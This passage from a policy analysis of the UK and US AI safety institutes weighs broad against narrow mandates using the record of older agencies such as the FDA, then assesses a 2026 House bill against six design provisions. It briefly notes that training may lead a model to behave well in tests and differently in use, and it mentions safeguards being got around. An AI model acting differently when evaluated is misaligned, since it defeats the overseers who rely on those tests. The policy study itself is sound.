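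One slow reply is weak evidence of a general problem, and staff may have been dealing with urgent tests. But the complaint points to a gap in accountability. MPs now mostly depend on ministers to answer for the institute, while a statute could require it to report to Parliament every year. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

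### A market in AI testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute should help build a private market in AI testing, which would widen its remit further. The government currently treats the institute and that market as separate. Narayan, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute, the growth of an AI assurance industry and regulation at the point of use as three different parts of British policy.

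The case for combining the first two is that the institute has staff who know which tests work. It has too few of them to examine every AI product, but it could publish testing methods for private firms and check whether the firms apply them properly. The testing firms would become a new group of clients, with somewhat different interests from the AI developers.

The danger depends on how ministers define the institute's job. Checking the quality of private testers would fit well with its existing goal. If ministers instead judged the institute by the size of the testing industry, its staff would have a reason to approve weak testing firms. Private testers also need customers, and a developer that can choose among them may pick the most lenient, as American lenders could when choosing a regulator before 2008. An institute without legal powers could do little about this except publish its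 criticisms.

### Creep, imposed duties or narrowing?

Very little of this history is mission creep in the strict sense. Lutnick and Kyle announced their changes openly, and each both narrowed and expanded his institute's mandate. The American work on foreign models and foreign regulation is a clear case of duties imposed without matching funding. Ministers also gave the UK institute new tasks, including Kyle's criminal misuse team and the work on standards, but it had a much larger budget to absorb them.

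The growth of the UK institute's advisory work comes closest to mission creep. Its founders expected its evidence to inform policy, but having a chief technology officer who also advised the prime minister is further from technical research than testing particular models, and writing a letter about the course of AI as a whole is further still. The label fits only partly, because the prime minister chose his own adviser, and if his office asked for the letter, writing it was an assigned task.

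In the United States, the halt on publication narrowed the institute's functions by instruction, without changing its written remit. The informal reporting line is harder to classify because it changed who directs the institute, not its tasks. Like mission creep, it began without any minister or legislator having to defend it in public, so outsiders learned of it mainly from unnamed officials.

The effects on staff and output are clearest at the American institute, which stopped publishing and, according to AP, lost staff as well as directors. The British institute continued to test models and publish results after Kyle removed bias from its remit. That change may still have done harm, mainly in the form of studies of bias that were never carried out. The difference between the two institutes cannot be attributed to their mandates alone. The British one has far more money, and both compete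 for specialists with AI companies that pay far more than governments do.

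## What the agency record implies for AI institutes

Two institutes that are about three years old provide too little evidence on their own to show the effects of a broad or narrow remit. Arguments for either must rely mostly on the record of older agencies, which contains support for both.

### The argument for a narrow mandate

People who want an institute to concentrate on a few dangers can argue as follows:

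1. An agency's attention is finite, so every added task takes effort away from the others.
2. Specialists want to work on one subject in depth, so an agency with many subjects will struggle to recruit and keep them.
3. Contested subjects make enemies, who may then attack the whole agency.
4. An AI institute should therefore test for a few dangers that nearly everyone accepts, and leave the rest to other bodies.

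New tasks take attention from old ones when they compete for the same staff. The FDA's former chief counsel complained in 2007 that each new statute forced the agency to abandon work on an old one. But many of the subjects an AI institute might add can build on its existing work. Once evaluators have access to a model and software for testing it, checking whether it can copy itself to another computer takes much less work than starting from nothing, much as the FDA could reuse its pet food tests on infant formula. Some subjects do need new people, since a cybersecurity expert cannot judge a model's advice on growing a virus. The concern about limited attention applies most to tasks that need different skills and have little connection with testing, such as persuading foreign governments not to regulate.

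The claim about specialists is weaker. The FDA's fee-funded drug reviews were among the strongest parts of the agency, even though it also regulated cosmetics and pet food. Gailmard and Patty's argument also implies that a stable remit does more to encourage expertise than a narrow one.

The record does show that agencies make enemies when they take on contested subjects. Gun research put the CDC's whole injury centre at risk, and a guideline on back pain led to a campaign to abolish the health agency that published it. In both cases, though, the subject was close to the agency's central purpose, so avoiding it meant giving up important work. Agencies also can't easily predict which subjects will cause trouble. The director of the National Bureau of Standards nearly lost his job in a dispute over battery powder. British ministers treated bias as the sensitive subject in 2025. A finding that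 a leading company's newest model is dangerous could cause a much bigger fight, but an institute that avoided such findings would have little reason to exist.

The argument therefore supports giving an institute few goals and few functions that require unrelated skills. It gives less support to limiting an institute to a short list of harms, unless its budget is very small, as the US institute's is.

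### The argument for a broad mandate

Supporters of a wider remit can start from a different set of worries:

1. A narrow agency deals with only a few firms and comes to depend on them.
2. It has few defenders when politicians turn against it.
3. It works from a fixed list of risks, which goes stale as the technology changes.
4. An AI institute should therefore cover many harms and do several kinds of work.

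The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on one lender for about an eighth of its income and failed to discipline it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was often strict, even though most of its income came from one industry's fees. Even where dependence is a problem, covering more harms would not solve it, because an AI institute would still depend on the same few developers. To depend on them less, it would need other clients, such as government departments that want a model tested before they buy it, or private testing firms that want someone to check their methods.

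An agency's defenders also come more from the clients it serves than from the subjects of its work, as the Office of Technology Assessment found when it lost the support of Congress, its only client. An AI institute may struggle to build such support, because people who escape a cyberattack thanks to its work will probably never know.

The worry about stale lists has the best support. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of financial stress tests, which estimate whether a firm would survive a bad scenario. Some firms faced these tests before the 2008 crisis, but the scenarios underestimated the damage from falling house prices. AI evaluators often use a similar method, red-teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave, and they tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell also describe the "Lucretius problem", the tendency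 to assume that no harm can be worse than the worst so far.

A broad mandate is only one remedy for this. The EPA covered dozens of environmental problems, yet its statutes kept directing money to hazardous waste while indoor radon got little attention. An institute could adapt better with a short list of problems that somebody must reconsider every two years than with a long list that nobody revisits.

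### Would a statute and more money matter more?

Both arguments may put too much weight on the breadth of an institute's mandate. Some evidence suggests that its legal footing and income matter more. Lewis found that American agencies created by statute were less likely to end than those created by executive action. The FDA's record is equally clear evidence that money matters, since all of its divisions shared the same broad mandate and those with growing fees did best.

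The evidence that funding protects an institute is stronger than the evidence that a statute does. The UK institute has no statute, but it has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and kept testing and publishing after ministers changed its remit. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute, and Congress closed it by not funding it. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also had a statute but still lost a large share of its staff in 2025.

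Even an income set by law may not protect an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had such an income, but an acting director declined to request the money. Staff at the FDA's tobacco centre lost their jobs even though industry fees fund the centre. A statute makes an agency harder to close and gives judges something to enforce, as when they blocked mass layoffs at the consumer bureau. But a hostile director can still stop most of an agency's work without closing it.

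The content of a mandate also matters, because a secure legal basis and funding do not resolve conflicts between an agency's goals. Although the Federal Reserve had a strong statute and its own income, it left its main power over unfair mortgages largely unused for 14 years. A permanent, well-funded AI institute that also had to promote the industry could afford excellent tests, but its managers would still have a reason to avoid looking for results that could hurt the industry.

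### Where the comparison fails

AI institutes mostly lack the power to compel firms, which most of these agencies had. This limits what the institutes can learn from the agencies, especially from the FDA, which many people have proposed as a model for regulating AI.

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow its instructions on how to run them. They also have a reason to behave well over many years, because a drug company earns most from its newest products and will soon need approval for the next one.

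The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to enter the market. In AI, by contrast, rich companies can treat fines as a normal business expense.

An AI institute's position is closer to the FDA's after it has approved a drug, when companies have less reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. If a regulator with the FDA's powers struggles to get promised evidence, an institute that relies on companies' goodwill should expect to miss some too.

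In the United States, however, access may be less voluntary than it looks. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the White House might already have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed a model after a reported White House request, although nobody outside government knew what standard the models had to meet. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for two of its models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Such pressure gives companies a reason to cooperate with the government. But the power belongs to the White House and the commerce secretary, and it strengthens the institute's scientists only if those officials must consider the scientists' findings.

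AI models also differ from drugs as products. A drug keeps the same formula after approval, but a developer or customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software, so test results from one version may not apply to the next. A drug that fails in trials can sit safely on a shelf, but thieves could copy an unreleased AI model, so an institute that sees models only shortly before release will miss part of the danger. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training may lead a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Older regulators have met something like this only occasionally, as when Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

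The small number of leading AI developers both helps and hinders an institute. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. The high cost of training leading models may keep the number low, though cheaper methods could let smaller developers in. But an institute that needs consent from five companies loses a fifth of its access if one refuses. Bank supervisors also deal with some very powerful firms, but they have legal powers and far more staff than an AI institute. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter.

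The institutes are young, which makes their future harder to predict. The FDA's predecessor could not block a new drug under the 1906 law, and Congress required review before sale only in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell take this as evidence that a weak regulator can learn and gain powers later. But they concede that this took decades, and that the most severe risks from AI might materialise before a regulator gains those powers. The institutes' survival so far is also weak evidence that they will last, because American agencies have tended to face the highest risk of closure between their fifth and twelfth years.

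### What the nuclear comparison adds

Writers on AI also look to nuclear technology for lessons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison point out that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development while governments led early nuclear work, and that countries do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

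Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people take seriously, and show what will not work. For example, many writers have studied the International Atomic Energy Agency and concluded that governments should not simply copy it for AI.

This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy hard to test. If nuclear policies that would work for AI count as models and those that would not count as warnings, almost any case offers a lesson. A more useful question is whether the cause of an old agency's success or failure is also present in the new one. Staff at a nuclear regulator and at an AI institute both have limited time and may both favour tasks their managers can count. Lessons about neglected goals should therefore carry over, unlike lessons that depend on being able to shut down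 a reactor.

By that standard, many recommendations from this literature fit a regulator better than an evaluator. One group of works in Hatz's review covers domestic safety regulation and draws on bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Several of these works recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. Others recommend that private auditors check companies' management and security while a public body tests the most dangerous capabilities. This division could suit AI institutes well, but somebody would still have to make developers submit to both kinds of check.

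### Six provisions and the cases behind them

The limits of the comparison matter less for some design choices, because a legislature can set an institute's goals, funding and reporting without giving it power over companies. The record of older agencies offers evidence for and against six such provisions.

If an institute's statute ranked one goal first, managers would know what to protect when time runs short. Congress gave the Forest Service several purposes without a clear order, and its staff favoured timber, which was the easiest to count. But ranking alone may not be enough. Congress made safety the Federal Aviation Administration's highest priority in 1996 without expecting the agency's work to change, and the agency went on delegating to manufacturers. An institute's statute could therefore put finding dangers first and also require managers to report how much staff time each goal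 receives.

Funding every new duty would guard against the kind of unfunded laws that weakened the FDA before 2007. But tying money to duties too rigidly is also risky. Congress tied the fees for the FDA's tobacco centre to the products of 2009, so the large amount of new work on e-cigarettes brought no new fees. AI changes faster than tobacco, so a fixed sum for each named danger would soon be out of date. Legislators could instead be required either to fund a new duty or to state which existing work should shrink.

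A government can also separate testing from promotion, as Congress did when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The main evidence against doing so is the breakup of the Minerals Management Service. Its leasing and safety officials needed much of the same information, and the Interior Department has now reunited them. In AI, how much separation would hinder the work depends on the task. Officials who oppose foreign regulation need little from the evaluators beyond their results, so they could easily work elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Comparisons of American and Chinese models should stay with the evaluators, because these comparisons use much the same methods as the institute's other tests.

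A duty to publish would help outside scientists check an institute's results and defend it, as they defended the National Bureau of Standards. But publishing can also hurt an agency. The one that published the back pain guideline lost more than a fifth of its budget after surgeons objected. For AI institutes, published details could also help attackers, and companies embarrassed by the findings could refuse access. A sensible rule would require an institute to publish the main conclusion of each evaluation within a fixed period, but let the director withhold dangerous details. The rule could also require the director to publish the number of evaluations withheld in full, so that outsiders could notice if publication stopped.

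A scheduled review of the risk list would guard against the kind of failure of imagination seen in the stress tests before 2008. But the EPA's experts could rank environmental problems and still not move money between them, so a review needs some connection to the budget. Very frequent reviews could also discourage specialists, who would never know whether their subject would stay on the list. A review every two or three years, with a published reason for any removal, would reduce that risk. Staff should still be able to add an urgent danger between reviews.

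Formal comment rights would let other agencies warn an AI institute about dangers it had missed. After Congress strengthened the role of wildlife agencies in hydroelectric licensing in 1986, the licensing commission attached more environmental conditions to licenses. Washington Mutual is a counterexample, because the Office of Thrift Supervision resisted the federal deposit insurer's requests for access. To make useful comments, other agencies therefore need to see the institute's evidence, and the institute should have to reply in writing.

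### The House bill on the US institute

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill to write the US institute into law, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. In August the tracking site Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action, and by early December news outlets had reported no vote by the full House. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

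A similar bill stalled after a committee approved it in September 2024, its last recorded action according to Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The 2026 bill has a better chance of revival than most because no committee member opposed it. But its prospects will depend partly on the new Democratic majority, which takes over in January according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

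The stated purpose of the 2024 bill was American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The purpose of the 2026 version still includes leadership but omits those three qualities. Its proposed name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, pairs protection with support for industry. A name set by statute would at least be harder to change than one chosen by a president or commerce secretary, although the bill still uses the older name, "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", in an amendment to the law's table of contents.

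The fullest public text of the duties is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. The centre's director would have to:

- evaluate and improve protections against misuse, including seven named types of attack such as model theft and tampering;
- set up voluntary agreements with developers outside adversary countries for testing national and economic security risks;
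- evaluate American and adversaries' systems, and compare progress in the United States with progress abroad;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them.

The director could also do anything else needed to measure risks, share information about them or support American leadership. This discretion would help the centre respond to new dangers and, by Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, could encourage staff to build expertise. But it could lead to mission creep, because almost any work on AI might support American leadership.

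At the committee meeting, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI that does AI research on its own. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* also records that they approved six other bills giving new AI or data centre work to NIST, the centre's parent body. Each addition to the centre's work is reasonable, but together they repeat the pattern that hurt the FDA, because the committee added duties while leaving the centre's proposed funding at $20 million a year.

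That sum is double what Congress allowed for 2026 but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* and thought the centre might need more than the proposed amendments would provide. Roll Call reported that he did not want funding to endanger the bill. His caution may be good tactics, but it postpones the hardest decision. Even if the bill authorised $100 million, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

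The cap on technical experts is a similar problem. The commerce secretary could hire ordinary staff without limit, but could appoint no more than 15 technical experts under rules that allow salaries as high as the vice president's. The higher salaries matter because AI companies pay far more than the government normally can. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Obernolte proposed an amendment to let the centre hire as many experts as its work required, but withdrew that one too.

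Measured against the six provisions, the bill does better on reporting and consultation than on goals and money.

| Provision | What the bill would do | Does it meet the provision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked primary goal | List risk measurement, information sharing and American leadership without ranking them | No |
| Money with each new duty | Authorise one annual sum, which members did not raise when they added duties | No |
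| Testing separate from promotion | Give both risk measurement and support for American leadership to one centre, without listing opposition to foreign regulation as a duty | Mostly no |
| Duty to publish | Let the director choose whether to publish evaluations, but require an annual report to two congressional committees | Partly |
| Scheduled review of the risk list | Require an annual account of emerging capabilities, but leave updates to the definition of covered systems to the director | Partly |
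| Comment rights for other agencies | Require the director to consult security, energy and science officials and report on this to Congress, without giving them a right to a written reply | Partly |

Legislators could improve several of these results with small changes to the wording. They could state that measuring risks comes first, require the director to publish the main conclusions of evaluations, and set a date for each update to the definition. None of this would cost much. The annual report is already a useful provision because it must cover the centre's budget, priorities and staff shortages. That would help members of Congress notice a decline like the consumer bureau's, though they would still have to act on it.

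The bill's confidentiality rules would make some other improvements harder. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage developers to share sensitive material. But if a developer's documents revealed a serious fault, the centre might be unable to tell the public, and a regulator could not use those documents to regulate the developer's related activities.

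The legal protection would also be temporary, because the section that creates the centre would expire five years after becoming law. Agencies with a built-in expiry date have been much more likely to end. If the bill passed in 2027, the institute would reach its deadline at about eight years old, when the risk of closure has tended to be high anyway. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the mandate, which has some value in a fast-moving field, but a scheduled review could achieve the same without putting every job at risk.

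The bill expressly gives the centre no power to regulate, so it would not solve the problem of voluntary access. Obernolte has sponsored a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a law could give an evaluator evidence that does not depend on a company's goodwill, if the evaluator had a right to see it.

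The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would instead put the institute into law as part of a much larger package. Roll Call reported that the package would also override many state AI laws, a far more divisive proposal. The larger package could give the institute stronger rules to work with, but it would also make the institute's legal status depend on a dispute that has little to do with testing. The smaller bill avoids that dispute, which may help explain why nobody on the committee voted against it.
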